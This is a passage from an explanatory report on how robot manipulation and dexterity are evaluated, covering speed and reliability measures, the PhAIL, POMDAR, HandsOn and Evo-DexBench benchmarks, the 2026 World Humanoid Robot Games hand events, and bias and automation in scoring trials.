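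The robustness score from signal temporal logic, which measures how far a trial was from breaking a rule, can also describe the quality of a movement. Computing the score requires a continuous record of every quantity in the rule. The researchers had noticed that the second policy seemed to hold the energy bar more securely, so they wrote a rule that the hand must be less than 0.25 above the table whenever the gripper is closing. The second policy had larger margins, meaning that it tended to grasp lower, which is consistent with the first policy's tendency to miss or drop the bar.

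They multiplied the gripper reading by 1,000 to separate the trials with no grasp clearly from the rest. A hand that never closed its gripper therefore scored about 9 instead of 0.009. An average of these scores would depend heavily on the factor of 1,000, even though the multiplication changes nothing about the robot's movements. It is more informative to report the height margin by itself, using only trials in which the gripper closed.

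Simulators make such measures much easier to collect. For each trial in the BEHAVIOR Challenge, a set of simulated household tasks, Stanford's evaluation program outputs a task success score, a normalised amount of movement and the simulated time. Entrants must report the prescribed trial for each starting scene, so they can't run a scene several times and submit the best result.

RoboEval, a 2025 simulated benchmark for two-armed robots, divides each task into stages and also measures faults that a success rate misses, such as objects slipping in the gripper, poor coordination between the arms and one arm doing most of the work. Policies with similar success rates carried out the tasks differently. RoboEval compared each measure of behaviour with success on each task and found a correlation in over half of these pairings. That supports using the measures for diagnosis, but in many cases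 better-looking movement was a poor guide to whether the robot would succeed.

### Speed and the price of failed attempts

The research group Epoch AI estimates that robots are typically 3 to 10 times slower than people at manipulation. It doesn't consider this the main obstacle to using them, because a robot can work 20 hours a day, and a household robot that works while its owner is out could be five times slower than a person and still be useful.

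The argument that robots can be slow in the home is persuasive, since nobody is waiting for the laundry. The argument that they can work longer hours is weaker. Twenty hours is 2.5 times an eight-hour shift, so a robot three times slower than a person still does slightly less in a day, and one ten times slower does far less. A business would need more than one such robot to replace each worker, and whether this makes sense depends on what the robots cost.

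Reported speed also depends on which trials evaluators time. They often average only the successful ones, which makes a robot look fast even if it succeeds quickly one time in ten and wastes several minutes the other nine times. For most buyers, a better measure is total time, including failed attempts, divided by the number of completed tasks. If attempts take about equally long, this equals the time per attempt divided by the success rate.

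Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) uses a measure of this kind for RoboDojo-RC, a benchmark on physical robots. The best language model completes roughly a tenth of the hardest tasks. Counting failed attempts, each completed task takes about half an hour and costs $115 in model usage. Playground calculates that at a success rate of about nine in ten, each completed task would take 3 minutes and cost $12, "purely by failing less". A single attempt must therefore take about 3 minutes and cost about $12, and most of the $115 goes to failed attempts. For this system, raising the success rate would reduce the time per completed task far more than moving the arm faster.

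### Long runs and human help

Most benchmark trials involve one task and then a reset. In a warehouse, the robot has to go straight on to the next item, so small failure rates add up. At 95% success per item, the chance of handling 20 items in a row without a failure is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. Raising that chance to 90% requires about 99.5% success per item.

This calculation assumes that failures are independent, and they often aren't. For example, an item that falls over may block the next three. When failures cluster, a robot with the same 95% average has more clean runs than the formula predicts, along with some very bad ones. Only a long run on the actual task will show whether a robot's failures cluster.

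Short tests are especially poor at telling good robots apart. Jason Ma of the robotics company Dyna said that "evaluation is the bottleneck" because a clear signal takes so long to get once models do fairly well (quoted in Paxton, 2026). A robot that succeeds on 99% of items has an 82% chance of getting through 20 items without a failure, and one that succeeds on 99.9% has a 98% chance. Both would probably complete a 20-item test perfectly, even though the first robot needs help ten times as often.

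For long runs, evaluators can count *interventions*, the occasions when a person has to step in, and report the average time between them. This needs a rule about when to step in, because an operator who stops the arm at every odd movement will produce a worse figure than a more patient one. The unit also matters, because the time between interventions can get shorter when a robot improves. If a robot handles one item a minute and fails on one in 20, it needs help about three times an hour. If it works twice as fast with the same reliability per item, it needs help about six times an hour, which halves the time between interventions.

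### PhAIL's picking test

PhAIL, the Physical AI Leaderboard, applies these production measures to moving items between bins. *Introducing PhAIL* describes a test in which an evaluator fills one bin with items, and a robot arm with a two-finger gripper has to move them one by one into another. The items are wooden spoons, towels, scissors and batteries. The robot has 30 seconds per item, so a typical trial with eight items lasts up to four minutes. When the robot finishes or the time runs out, the evaluator records how many items it moved.

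The software picks the policy at random, and the evaluator doesn't know which one is running. The evaluator can press a safety stop, which has been useful because robots have tried to put one bin inside the other or push a bin off the table. The organisers record video and robot data for every run so others can check the scores.

The launch results from March 2026 cover four policies with hundreds of runs each. Three are large pre-trained models that the organisers trained further on this task, and the fourth, ACT, was trained only on the organisers' own data. The last column below is items per hour multiplied by the time between failures or assists.

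| Who or what did the picking | Items per hour | Share of items moved | Minutes between failures or assists | Items moved between failures or assists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person, by hand | 1,331 | 100% | – | – |
| Person operating the robot remotely | 330 | 100% | – | – |
| π0.5 | 64 | 48.5% | 4.0 | 4.3 |
| GR00T N1.6 | 60 | 47.7% | 3.9 | 3.9 |
| ACT | 44 | 35.0% | 3.6 | 2.6 |
| SmolVLA | 18 | 10.8% | 2.7 | 0.8 |

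The best policy moved 64 items an hour, slightly under 5% of a person's speed. These policies are older than the language models that lead Playground's index, so their results are a poor guide to the best robots of late 2026, though the test's design is less dated.

The second row of the table is the most useful. A person controlling the same arm remotely is four times slower than a person using their hands, and this part of the gap comes from the arm, the gripper and the remote controls. The best policy is another five times slower than the remote operator. If the table compared the policy only with human hands, readers would attribute the whole gap to the policy.

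For slow policies, the share of items moved is close to a second measurement of speed. The time limit is 30 seconds per item, so a robot has to average 120 items an hour to empty the bin. At π0.5's speed of 64 items an hour, a policy that works for the whole trial can move only 53% of the items, and π0.5 moved 48.5%. The same calculation gives 50% for GR00T, 37% for ACT and 15% for SmolVLA, all within about five points of the measured shares. A longer time limit would distinguish slow robots from those that can't pick up a battery at all.

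Time between failures has a related problem. If a trial that runs out of time counts as a failure, a policy can't get much above four minutes until it starts emptying bins. The measure also makes slow robots look better than they are. SmolVLA's 2.7 minutes is about two-thirds of π0.5's 4.0, but SmolVLA moves less than one item between failures, while π0.5 moves more than four. Someone who has to walk over and help would care more about the number of items moved.

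The results also varied with the item and the layout. On average, the policies moved 50.3% of the wooden spoons and 27.3% of the batteries. The organisers link this to training data, because they had 340 minutes of demonstrations for spoons and 134 for batteries, and they report a correlation of 0.96 between training time and items per hour. That correlation is based on four kinds of item, and a wooden spoon may be easier to grip than a battery. There is stronger evidence that the camera's view matters, because GR00T's share of items moved fell by 22 percentage points when one bin blocked the external camera's view of the other, with the same robot, task and items.

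## Dexterity: what it is and how it is tested

Dexterity is skill in moving and reorienting objects with the hand. Medicine and robotics roughly agree on this, but they disagree about what a hand has to do to count as dexterous, and the definition chosen changes which robots rank highest. Suppose a robot picks up a mug by the rim, puts it down and picks it up again by the handle, where a person would probably turn the mug in their fingers. The robot has completed the task, but under some definitions it has shown no dexterity.

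### Competing definitions

Liconti, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *A Benchmark of Dexterity for Anthropomorphic Robotic Hands*, review how both fields have defined dexterity. Early medical researchers separated *fine* dexterity, which is coordinated finger movement with small objects, from *gross* dexterity, which is movement of the whole hand and arm with larger ones. Later definitions from rehabilitation put more weight on speed and on completing useful tasks.

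Roboticists first defined dexterity in terms of the hand's mechanism. Mark Cutkosky argued in 1989 that it depends on *manipulability*, meaning how freely a grasp can impart motions to the object, and on *workspace*, the region that the fingers can reach. Engineers can calculate both from the geometry of a hand and its grasp. Antonio Bicchi later emphasised repositioning and turning an object within the hand. Abuelsamen similarly defines a dexterous hand as one that can change an object's position or orientation without putting it down. Holding an object is a static problem of whether the contacts stop it from moving, while manipulating it within the hand is dynamic because the fingers have to let go and make contact again elsewhere while the object stays held.

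Two hard-to-classify robots show how much these definitions differ. One is a two-finger gripper on a very precise arm, and it can thread a needle. The other is a five-finger hand that can hold almost anything but never moves an object within its grasp.

| Definition | Gripper that threads a needle | Five-finger hand that only holds |
|---|---|---|
| Fine or gross dexterity | Fine, judging by the object, though the fingers only open and close | Gross at most |
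| Manipulability and workspace | Low, because the arm supplies nearly all the motion | Possibly high, if its joints could move the object |
| Repositioning within the hand | None | None |
| Speed and completion on tasks | Good on this task | Good on grasping tasks, poor on most others |

The gripper that threads the needle is not dexterous by Bicchi's criterion, although anyone watching would call the robot skilful. The skill is mostly in the arm and its controller, and the same gripper on a shaky arm would miss the eye. The definitions partly disagree about whether dexterity belongs to the hand or to the whole robot. Someone choosing a hand to buy needs a definition that covers the hand alone, but someone who wants needles threaded needs one that includes the arm and controller.

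The five-finger hand causes trouble for Cutkosky's measures, which give it credit for motions it never makes.

Defining dexterity as performance avoids both problems but raises the problem of which tasks to choose. Some sewing machines have a lever that threads the needle, but few people would call the lever dexterous, since it can do nothing else. A performance test therefore needs a range of tasks and a reason for choosing them.

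### Counting joints

Manufacturers often advertise a hand by its *degrees of freedom*, the number of joint movements that its controller can command independently. In August 2026 the Beijing newspaper 北京日报 put the human hand at about 25 degrees of freedom and the leading robot hands at 19 to 23 (*机器人灵巧手这样练成“稳”与“准”*). Manufacturers also advertise range of motion, number of motors and finger speed. All of these are *proxies* for dexterity. They describe what a hand might be able to do, and they can be measured without the hand picking anything up.

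A designer can compute proxies with little effort before building the hand. Proxies can help identify a hand's limits. For example, a hand whose fingers can't spread sideways will struggle with any task that requires it. Proxies are much worse at showing that a hand can do a task, because a hand with 23 well-made joints may still have slippery fingertips or a controller that can't coordinate the joints.

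Published robot hands are not easy to compare. Liconti and colleagues looked at two humanlike hands described in *Nature Communications*, the SMA Hand and the ILDA Hand, and found that the two papers shared only one measure, the region the fingers can reach. The rest of each evaluation used postures and tasks that the hand's designers chose themselves.

### The hand and its controller

When a robot drops a pen, the hand may be incapable of the required movement, or the controller may have commanded the wrong one. An evaluator can separate these explanations by comparing several hands under the same controller, or several controllers on the same hand.

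In the first kind of test, a person usually controls the robot through *teleoperation*. They move their fingers inside a tracking glove or in front of a camera, and software translates the movements into commands for the robot's joints. This is useful because it removes the trained policy, which is often the weakest part of the system, from the test.

A successful teleoperation test is stronger evidence about a robot hand than a failed one. If a person can turn a pen in the robot's fingers, the hand is capable of it, so a policy that fails with the same hand is at fault. If the person can't, the hand may still be capable, because the operator may need more practice or the software may translate thumb movements badly. Much of a person's skill can be lost in remote control, as the fourfold slowdown of PhAIL's remote operator showed.

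Liconti and colleagues ran two of their tasks, 20 trials each, with the same robot hands and software, and changed only the device that tracked the operator's fingers. Scores were consistently lower with an Apple Vision Pro headset than with motion-capture gloves, mainly because the operator's thumb hid the other fingers from the headset's cameras. A laboratory that used the headset and another that used gloves could therefore rank the same two hands in opposite orders.

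### From wooden blocks to test boards

The Box and Blocks test is a much older performance test that therapists use with people. A patient moves small wooden cubes one at a time over a partition from one half of a box to the other, and the score is the number moved in a minute. The YCB project, which put together a standard set of objects for robot research, included the test for use with robots.

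Box and Blocks is simple to run, and its results are hard to dispute. But it tests gross dexterity, and the two-finger gripper could do well at it with a fast arm. The five-finger hand that only holds objects might also do well, because a cube needs no adjustment between pick-up and release.

Later tests were designed to measure what the fingers contribute, using tasks from *taxonomies*, which are classifications of what human hands do. The developmental researchers Elliott and Connolly described 13 patterns of finger coordination in 1984, such as rolling a small object between thumb and forefinger. The GRASP taxonomy lists 33 stable one-handed grasps, sorted by which parts of the hand press against each other and where the thumb goes. A taxonomy gives test designers a reason for including a task and makes it harder for them to pick only tasks that suit a hand they favour.

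The Elliott and Connolly Benchmark turns the first list into a test for robot hands. The fingers have to slide, roll or turn an object relative to the palm without help from the arm, the wrist or a table. The gripper with the needle would score close to zero. Liconti and colleagues object that the benchmark has no pure grasping tasks and usually relies on cameras to follow markers on the object, which the fingers can block from view. Another test has 50 tasks covering grasps, thumb positions and basic movements within the hand, but it mostly records pass or fail and doesn't specify which objects to use, so two laboratories may be testing different things.

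In 2022 Elangovan and colleagues published a motorised board with 24 tasks, including turning threaded parts, using tools on nuts and bolts, and solving puzzles. These are closer to work that someone might want a robot to do. Liconti and colleagues count it as a weakness that the tasks come from existing dexterity tests rather than a taxonomy. That seems a little harsh, since a buyer probably cares more about whether a robot can handle bolts than about whether the tasks cover all 13 finger patterns.

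### POMDAR's tasks and scaffolds

Liconti and colleagues built the 18 tasks in their benchmark, POMDAR, from 14 manipulation patterns and the 33 GRASP types. Sixteen of the grasps occur within the manipulation patterns, so one task can often test both a grasp and a pattern. Twelve tasks involve manipulation, such as using scissors and chopsticks, rotating a thin stick, turning a wheel and unscrewing a plastic thread. The other six test only grasping, with cylinders, spheres and discs. Laboratories can 3D-print the parts.

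The difficulty with such tasks is that a robot can often get the same result by other means. It can tilt its wrist instead of rolling the object, let gravity turn a stick, or rest the object against its palm. POMDAR blocks these with *scaffolds*, which are rods, rails and other mechanical guides:

- In the vertical tasks, the hand pulls an object up a rod with a series of notches. It has to twist the object to pass each notch, by 15 degrees to either side at first and by 45 degrees at the end.
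- In the horizontal tasks, the hand moves an object along a rail whose curves become sharper. The scissors task has six curves and the chopsticks task three.
- In the rotation tasks, the hand has to keep turning an object. Some of these use a clutch that holds the object up while the fingers reposition themselves.

In most of these tasks the arm is allowed to move along only one axis, and in some it is not allowed to move at all, so the fingers have to do the twisting. The scaffolds also make scoring easy, because anyone can count how many notches the object has passed.

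However, scaffolds remove part of the problem. A rod that keeps a stick in place also stops the hand from dropping it, and much of the difficulty of in-hand manipulation is keeping control of an object while the contacts change. Liconti and colleagues left scaffolds out of the grasping tasks because they would prop up weak grasps. The same concern applies to some of the manipulation tasks. They report that unscrewing the thread and spinning a geared wheel were easier partly because briefly losing contact did no harm.

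To set a human baseline, six people did every task three times. They saw the start and the goal but got no instructions on how to move between them. A motion-capture glove recorded their hand movements, and the recordings clustered by task, which suggests that the scaffolds led different people to use the same movements. That is good evidence that the tasks test the intended movement patterns in people, but a robot hand with different proportions might still complete them with other movements.

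The robot test used four versions of the ORCA hand. The simpler versions were the same hand with some joints locked, so the motors, materials and software didn't change. The simplest had a thumb and index finger with 5 degrees of freedom, according to the main text (a figure caption gives the minimum as 2). The full hand had five fingers and 16 degrees of freedom. One operator controlled all four versions, completing five practice trials and then 20 recorded trials for each task with each version.

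Scores generally rose with degrees of freedom, but unevenly. The paper plots the scores without listing them, so the pattern is more useful than any single value. In the grasping tasks, all four versions of the hand could pick up the objects. Adding a third finger helped a lot, mostly by making grasps steadier, but going from three fingers to five added little when the fingers couldn't spread sideways. Sideways movement mattered most in tasks such as chopsticks, which only some versions could do. For scissors, pinching and the thread, the operator used the same strategy with every version and the scores were similar. No version could reliably do the rotation tasks with the clutch.

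More joints did help on the whole in this experiment, so the joint count is more informative than the argument above might suggest. But the count alone is misleading, because the benefit also depends on what the added joints do. A designer with a budget for a few more motors would do better to add a third finger to a two-finger hand, or sideways movement to a five-finger hand, than to add two more fingers that only curl.

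### Checking the POMDAR formula

Each task gets a score from 0 upwards:

score = 0.8 × correctness + 0.2 × speed

For most manipulation tasks, correctness is the share of the notches, curves or rotation that the hand completed. For the grasping tasks, correctness is 0 if the hand never lifts the object, 0.5 if it lifts the object but drops it on the way, and 1 if it delivers the object. Speed is the average human time divided by the robot's time, so a robot that takes four times the average human time scores 0.25.

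Suppose a rod has five notches and the hand clears three of them at a quarter of human speed. Correctness is 0.6, and the score is 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.25, or 0.53. A hand that finishes the task at human speed scores 1.

Liconti and colleagues give correctness the larger weight because robot hands still struggle to complete these tasks at all. That is reasonable for now, but speed then has very little influence on the score. A hand that finishes the task scores at least 0.8 however long it takes. If a person needs ten seconds, a hand that needs 100 seconds scores 0.82 and one that needs 20 seconds scores 0.9, although the second is five times faster.

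The paper describes the score as a measure of *throughput*, which normally means work done per unit of time. Measuring that would require multiplying correctness by speed, which would give the slow hand in this example a score of 0.1 and the faster one 0.5. Because the score adds the two terms instead, it is closer to a progress score with a bonus for speed.

There is a more serious problem with unfinished tasks. The paper defines speed by the time a system takes to complete the task, and gives no rule for a task that it doesn't complete. One option is to stop the clock when the attempt ends. Here is what would happen on the five-notch rod, if a person takes ten seconds:

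| What the hand does | Correctness | Speed | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clears all five notches in 40 seconds | 1 | 0.25 | 0.85 |
| Clears three, and the attempt ends after 40 seconds | 0.6 | 0.25 | 0.53 |
| Clears three, and the attempt ends after 10 seconds | 0.6 | 1 | 0.68 |
| Clears three, and the attempt ends after 5 seconds | 0.6 | 2 | 0.88 |

Under this rule, a hand that gets stuck and stops early would score higher than one that finishes the task. The simplest fix is to give no speed points for an unfinished task, which would make the last three scores 0.48.

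The missing upper limit on speed causes a similar problem across tasks. Liconti and colleagues set no limit so that a future hand with superhuman performance could score above 1. But a hand that did one task at six times human speed would score 2 on it, and could fail a second task completely and still average 1, the same as a person who did both. Today's teleoperated hands are much slower than that, so this hardly matters yet. Capping speed at 1 in the overall score and reporting the actual times separately would prevent the problem later.

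The comparison with human times also slightly favours the robot. The participants had no practice trials and their average includes first attempts, whereas the robot's operator had five tries to find a good strategy. Practised people would presumably be faster, which would lower every speed score.

### HandsOn

POMDAR compares different hands under the same operator, while two simulated benchmarks from October 2026 compare different controllers on the same hand. *HandsOn* (Luo, He and colleagues, 2026) tests ten control methods on one pair of simulated arms, each with a five-finger hand that has 20 controllable joints. Human operators wearing gloves recorded 18,000 successful demonstrations with the same hands, which shows that the hardware can do the tasks and that a policy's failure is probably due to the controller.

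Policies can learn 50 of the 66 tasks from demonstrations. The other 16 test whether they can handle new objects, new combinations of skills and soft materials without having seen the task done. Each task has its own success check, which includes any requirement to release the object or hold it still. The time limit is three times the length of a fairly slow human demonstration (the 75th percentile).

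The best trained policy, OpenWAM, succeeded in 29.1% of trials on the 50 tasks. On the other 16, no trained policy reached 1%. Luo and colleagues also grouped the 50 tasks by the hand skill that decides success, and the results by group are more informative about dexterity than the overall success rate. The figures below for trained policies combine the results of eight policies, each given 100 trials per task. GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's general model, had ten trials per task.

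| Skill that decides success | Tasks | Trained policies | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pushing or flicking without a grasp | 2 | 51.3% | 35.0% |
| Moving a hinge, drawer or lid | 6 | 42.9% | 6.7% |
| Picking up, moving and releasing | 13 | 34.9% | 6.9% |
| Working a button, trigger or knob | 9 | 14.0% | 2.2% |
| Pouring or filling | 3 | 13.4% | 0% |
| Turning or regrasping an object in the hands | 5 | 11.4% | 8.0% |
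| Using a tool on another object | 6 | 2.9% | 0% |
| Fitting parts precisely | 6 | 2.2% | 0% |

The first three rows cover 21 of the 50 tasks and account for about three-quarters of the trained policies' successes. A good gripper could probably do many of those tasks. Only five tasks mainly require what Bicchi would call dexterity, and the policies succeeded on those about one time in nine. The 29.1% figure therefore mostly measures pushing, opening and carrying rather than finger skill.

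After Luo and colleagues adjusted for task length and the amount of training data, finger actuation, in-hand turning, tool use and precise fitting were still 20 to 25 percentage points below picking and placing, so those two factors don't fully explain the gap.

Their analysis of the failures shows that finger skill involves more than getting hold of an object. In one task, the robot has to move a computer mouse onto a pad and then click it. The trial ends if the robot clicks too early, which happened in 443 of 800 trials, usually because the fingers pressed the button as they closed around the mouse. In another task, two hands have to set two knobs at the same time. Both knobs reached their targets at some point in 219 of 800 trials, but both were on target at once in only 38, and only five trials succeeded. The hands tended to turn a knob straight past its target. Two policies opened a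 laptop to the requested angle in 73 and 71 of 100 trials, but the laptop was still at that angle at the end of only 23 trials with the first policy, compared with 67 with the second.

GPT-6 Astra had no training on the tasks and no demonstrations. It used camera images to specify a position for each palm and a target for every finger joint, and the simulation was paused while it worked. It succeeded in 26 of 500 trials on the main tasks and three of 160 (1.9%) on the others. The 1.9% rate was higher than any trained policy's on those tasks, but it rests on only three successes. About 39% of GPT-6 Astra's trials ended because it reached the limit on calls to the model, so its results partly depend on that limit. A newer model, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored about twice as high as GPT-6 Astra on the physical Ember-0 test.

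Including speed in the definition of dexterity also changes the ranking here, using the same recordings. If only trials finished within the slow human time count, OpenWAM drops from first place to sixth with 8.3%, and Physical Intelligence's π0.5 leads with 14.6%. Of the 28 pairs of trained policies, 12 change order.

### Evo-DexBench

*Evo-DexBench* (Cheng, Mao and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a policy that has learned a hand skill can use it on a new object. It sorts 30 simulated tasks into six families: pressing buttons, rotating things, taking objects out of or putting them into closed spaces, arranging several objects, assembling parts, and controlling jointed objects with two hands. Each family has four tasks with 50 demonstrations each and a fifth, the target, with eight. In the rotation family, for example, a policy learns from tasks like turning a tap and a coffee-machine knob,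 then has to turn a dishwasher knob.

Each policy gets 100 trials per task, and 80 of them change the camera, the lighting, the physics or the positions of objects. The best of six policies, π0.5, succeeded in 24.4% of trials overall. No policy succeeded in more than 15% of trials on the six target tasks. Training on related tasks raised π0.5's average on the target tasks by 4.2 percentage points over training on the eight demonstrations alone.

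Success rates differ even more between the families than between the skill groups in HandsOn. On the tasks with 50 demonstrations, π0.5 succeeded in 59.8% of rotation trials, 3% of assembly trials and 1% of trials that involved arranging several objects. Touch seems to help with some of the families. Each simulated hand has 123 touch sensors, and a policy designed to use them did better on average with them than without in five of the six families.

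Evo-DexBench also reports a progress score, which is the highest stage the robot reached. Cheng and colleagues judge success and progress separately, so a robot can succeed without reaching the first stage. For example, to turn on a computer display, the robot has to press the power button in far enough for a moment, while the first stage requires a fingertip within 5 cm of the button. If the robot presses the button with a knuckle or its palm and the fingertip never gets that close, the trial is a success with a progress score of zero.

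Pressing the button with a knuckle is fine if the goal is to turn on the display, and people do it when their hands are full, but it bypasses a test of finger control, much as tilting the wrist does in POMDAR. The success rate is based on the definition of dexterity as task completion, while the progress score also depends on a view of how a hand should complete the task. Neither is wrong, but the two numbers can move in opposite directions, and a reader who sees only one won't know why.

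A stiff rod could also do some of the button tasks. The toaster task requires only that the slider move down 6.2 cm. It belongs in the benchmark as an example of pressing, but success at it is very little evidence of a five-fingered hand's dexterity.

### Hand events at the World Humanoid Robot Games

Simulated benchmarks compare policies with each other, whereas the second World Humanoid Robot Games had autonomous robots compete directly against teleoperated ones on physical tasks. The Beijing government's *2nd World Humanoid Robot Games* (2026) lists the Games for 22 to 26 August 2026. 董, 杜 and 任 (2026), in *鲸算π丨灵巧手还没练成“全能手”，今年却已经融了300多亿*, report that 111 teams entered eight new events for robot hands: assembling parts with a power tool, weighing powder, building with blocks, hammering nails, opening bottles, unpacking boxes, moving beans with tweezers and connecting cables.

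Most of the scoring rules are simple. In the powder event, the robot scoops salt until the scale shows 20.0 grams, plus or minus 0.5, and the shortest time wins (李, 2026, *第二届世界人形机器人运动会丨多一勺少一勺都不行！看灵巧手机器人如何拿捏“20克”粉末称量*). In the hammering event, the score is the number of nails driven in five minutes, and the referee says that nails driven in at a slant don't count (央视新闻, 2026, *视频丨钉钉固定、拆箱拆包……机器人从“能走能跳”迈向“能干细活”*).

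Teams that teleoperated their robots received only half their score. The chief referee, Wang Shilong, told 北京日报 that the rule was meant to encourage teams to build robots that work by themselves (*关注第二届世界人形机器人运动会｜八大难题考验机器人指尖功夫*, 2026).

Autonomous teams made up only about a tenth of those that finished in the finals, but they won four of the eight gold medals. None finished in the other four events (hammering, bottles, boxes and cables), so autonomous teams won every event in which at least one of them finished. The halved scores make it hard to judge how strongly this result favors autonomy.

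北京日报's *8个机器人“指尖冠军”出炉 灵巧手比拼0.1毫米的精细* (2026) reports that the bronze medallists in the bean event, whose robot a student controlled remotely, moved 71 beans in the final, which counted as 35.5 after halving. The autonomous team that took gold could have won with as few as 36 beans, though it may have moved far more. Publishing the raw counts alongside the weighted ones would show which robot was better with tweezers.

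The same student's team had moved 33 beans in the preliminary round about a week earlier. In between, they changed how the robot held the tweezers and adjusted the software. Because the score doubled in a week, it reflects practice and preparation much more than the hand.

The events also gave some evidence on whether hands with more joints perform better. The OmniHand, made by 临界点, was used in seven of the eight winning entries. According to *“积木搭建”、“粉末称重”、“镊子夹豆”……来看机器人如何“一手打天下”* (2026), technical staff told 紫牛新闻 that it did not have the most degrees of freedom of the hands there. Another robot, with 60 degrees of freedom in its whole body, moved three beans under remote control in its first competition. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because its team had entered nearly every event without training specifically for any of them. The seven golds are also imperfect evidence about the OmniHand,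 because the organisers and manufacturers supplied hands to teams free of charge, and a hand that many strong teams use will win more medals.

The autonomous winners of the power-tool event did well at lining up a screwdriver with the slot of a screw. This combines using a tool with a precise fit, which the trained policies in HandsOn mostly couldn't do. The winning team got its positioning error below 0.1 mm. It had built its system for that one task, with separate software to detect tilted screws and to stop tightening at the right force, and it had retrained its vision software after the lights in the hall spoiled its preliminary round. The HandsOn policies each had to learn 50 tasks. A robot can evidently do one delicate job to a high standard well before any single policy can do a few dozen of them. The needle-threading gripper is another example, though it lacks a full set of fingers.

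## Human scorers and the models that replace them

People scored most of the physical trials described so far, and usually also set up the scene and decided when to stop the robot. An evaluator can favour one policy at each of these steps, usually without meaning to.

### How bias enters a trial

Suppose an engineer compares their new policy with an old one by scoring both on the mug task. The most obvious problem is that the engineer knows which policy is running. If the new policy leaves the mug just touching the tape, the engineer may pass it but be stricter when the old one does the same. A vague criterion, like the first one for pouring ice, allows more of this bias.

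Scorers who trained the robot may also bias how the trials are set up. Kress-Gazit and colleagues observe that people who collect demonstrations learn how to set up the robot and the scene for the best chance of success. The engineer might turn the mug's handle towards the gripper out of habit, because it faced that way in the demonstrations. Every score could then be correct, but the trials would be easier than if a stranger had set them up.

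The scorer may also stop a trial early or late. *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (Toyota Research Institute, 2025) tested policies on physical robots and in simulation. On one task, turning a mug the right way up, every policy did better on the physical robot. The operator decided when each physical trial ended, whereas the simulator stopped at a fixed time. When the researchers cut the physical trials off at the simulator's limit, the success rate was about as low as in simulation, so most of the apparent difference came from the stopping rule. A scorer who favors one policy could easily give it a few more seconds than another.

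Blind scoring deals with the first problem, since evaluators can't favour a policy if they don't know which one is running. The order has to be random too, or evaluators could identify a new policy that always goes second. The Toyota team grouped its trials into bundles. Within each bundle, every policy attempted the same starting arrangement once, in random order, so a change in the lighting between bundles affected all the policies alike. Blinding is never perfect, because evaluators can learn how a policy moves. An evaluator who has repeatedly watched one hover above the mug will probably recognise it.

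The other safeguards help when blinding fails or doesn't apply. An evaluator who took no part in collecting demonstrations has no habits from that work to carry into the set-up. A criterion that someone else wrote in advance leaves the scorer less room to interpret a result generously. A fixed time limit removes the decision about when to stop.

Video lets a second person check the scores later, but it usually shows less than the evaluator saw, because the evaluator could lean over and look behind an object.

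### Toyota's check of its own scorers

During each of the Toyota team's physical trials, an evaluator filled in a rubric with questions such as whether the robot grasped the apple and whether it dropped it. Other people later re-scored about 27% of nearly 2,700 trials. They disagreed with the original scores on overall success in 2.31% of cases and on rubric answers in 6.25%.

That is roughly 17 disagreements about success in about 730 trials. The team usually gave each policy 50 trials per task, so at this rate a second scorer would change about one result, or two percentage points. Chance can easily shift a success rate by more than that over 50 trials, so scoring errors are a minor source of uncertainty in this study. The team also compared each recorded success with the result that the rubric answers implied, and corrected five trials. Any laboratory that uses rubrics can make this comparison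 with little effort.

High agreement can be misleading when nearly all trials end the same way. If 95% of trials fail, two people who write "failure" almost every time without looking will rarely disagree. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The Toyota scorers agreed on 97.69% of trials. If half of all trials were successes, chance agreement would be 50% and kappa would be 0.95. If nine in ten were successes, chance agreement would be 82% and kappa would be 0.87. Both values are high, so the scorers applied the rules the same way.

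Agreement between scorers doesn't show that their criterion is right. If the criterion for the coffee-dispenser task requires only that the mug be near the dispenser, careful scorers will agree that a mug lying on its side there passes. Testing the criterion requires judging the trials by another standard, for instance by asking the people who will drink the coffee whether they would accept the result.

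Scorers can also agree because they all missed the same event. *SafeStage* (2026), a benchmark for the safety of robot manipulation, compared automatic safety checks with the judgements of human reviewers, who watched videos of 240 simulated trials without seeing the automatic results. The published precision of 95.81% and recall of 98.77% correspond to nine disagreements. In seven of them, the program reported a violation and the reviewer saw none. Some of the seven may be program errors, but *SafeStage* notes that brief contacts and small clearance violations are hard to see in video, a difficulty that a program reading exact positions from a simulator doesn't have.

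### How AutoEval scores and resets

Scoring by hand is also slow. AutoEval, the system of Zhou and colleagues whose evaluation loop appeared in the first section, trains one model to score the trials and another to put the objects back. For the task of opening a drawer, it works like this:

1. Someone moves the robot by remote control and saves about 1,000 images of the drawer open and closed, which takes less than ten minutes.
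2. The engineers label the images and use them to train a *vision-language model*, which takes images and text as input, to answer the question "Is the drawer open?" They use this *success classifier* only once it is right on more than 95% of test images. If it falls short, they add images that it got wrong and train it again.
3. They obtain a *reset policy* that returns the scene to a suitable starting state. For most tasks they train it on 50 to 100 demonstrations, but a fixed script can close a drawer.
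4. During the evaluation, the policy under test runs for a set number of steps. The classifier scores the final image, and the reset policy restores the scene.
5. Another classifier checks the reset. If repeated resets fail, the system sends a message to a person on call.

Zhou and colleagues compared AutoEval with human evaluation for six policies on five tasks, with 50 trials of each policy on each task. The correlation between the two sets of success rates averaged 0.942, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relationship. In total, AutoEval counted 408 successes in 1,500 trials, while human evaluators counted 379.

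These totals include a poor result on folding a cloth. AutoEval gave a policy called Open π0 12 successes in 50 trials and the human evaluation gave it 3, so it ranked second under AutoEval but fourth under the human evaluation. Chance may explain part of the gap, but the criteria may also have differed. People accepted a cloth folded at least a quarter of the way along the diagonal, while the classifier was asked only whether the cloth was "folded or unfolded".

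The high correlation is also less impressive because the policies' success rates differed so widely. Human evaluators recorded no successes in 13 of the 30 combinations of policy and task. Almost any scoring method can separate a policy that never opens the drawer from one that opens it in 40 of 50 trials. Comparing two policies whose success rates are a few percentage points apart would be a harder test.

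Zhou and colleagues examined 50 trials of putting a plastic aubergine in a sink and found three false successes, which they attribute to failed resets. If the aubergine is still in the sink when a trial starts, a policy that does nothing will count as successful, as in the simulated scenes where a box started above its goal.

Over 24 hours, one station ran about 850 trials, and a person had to step in three times. Zhou and colleagues estimate that this took three minutes of human work instead of the 16 hours needed for manual evaluation, a saving of over 99%. But setting up a new task takes one to three hours of work, which reduces the first day's saving to about 80% to 93%. The saving approaches 99% only if people keep using the same station.

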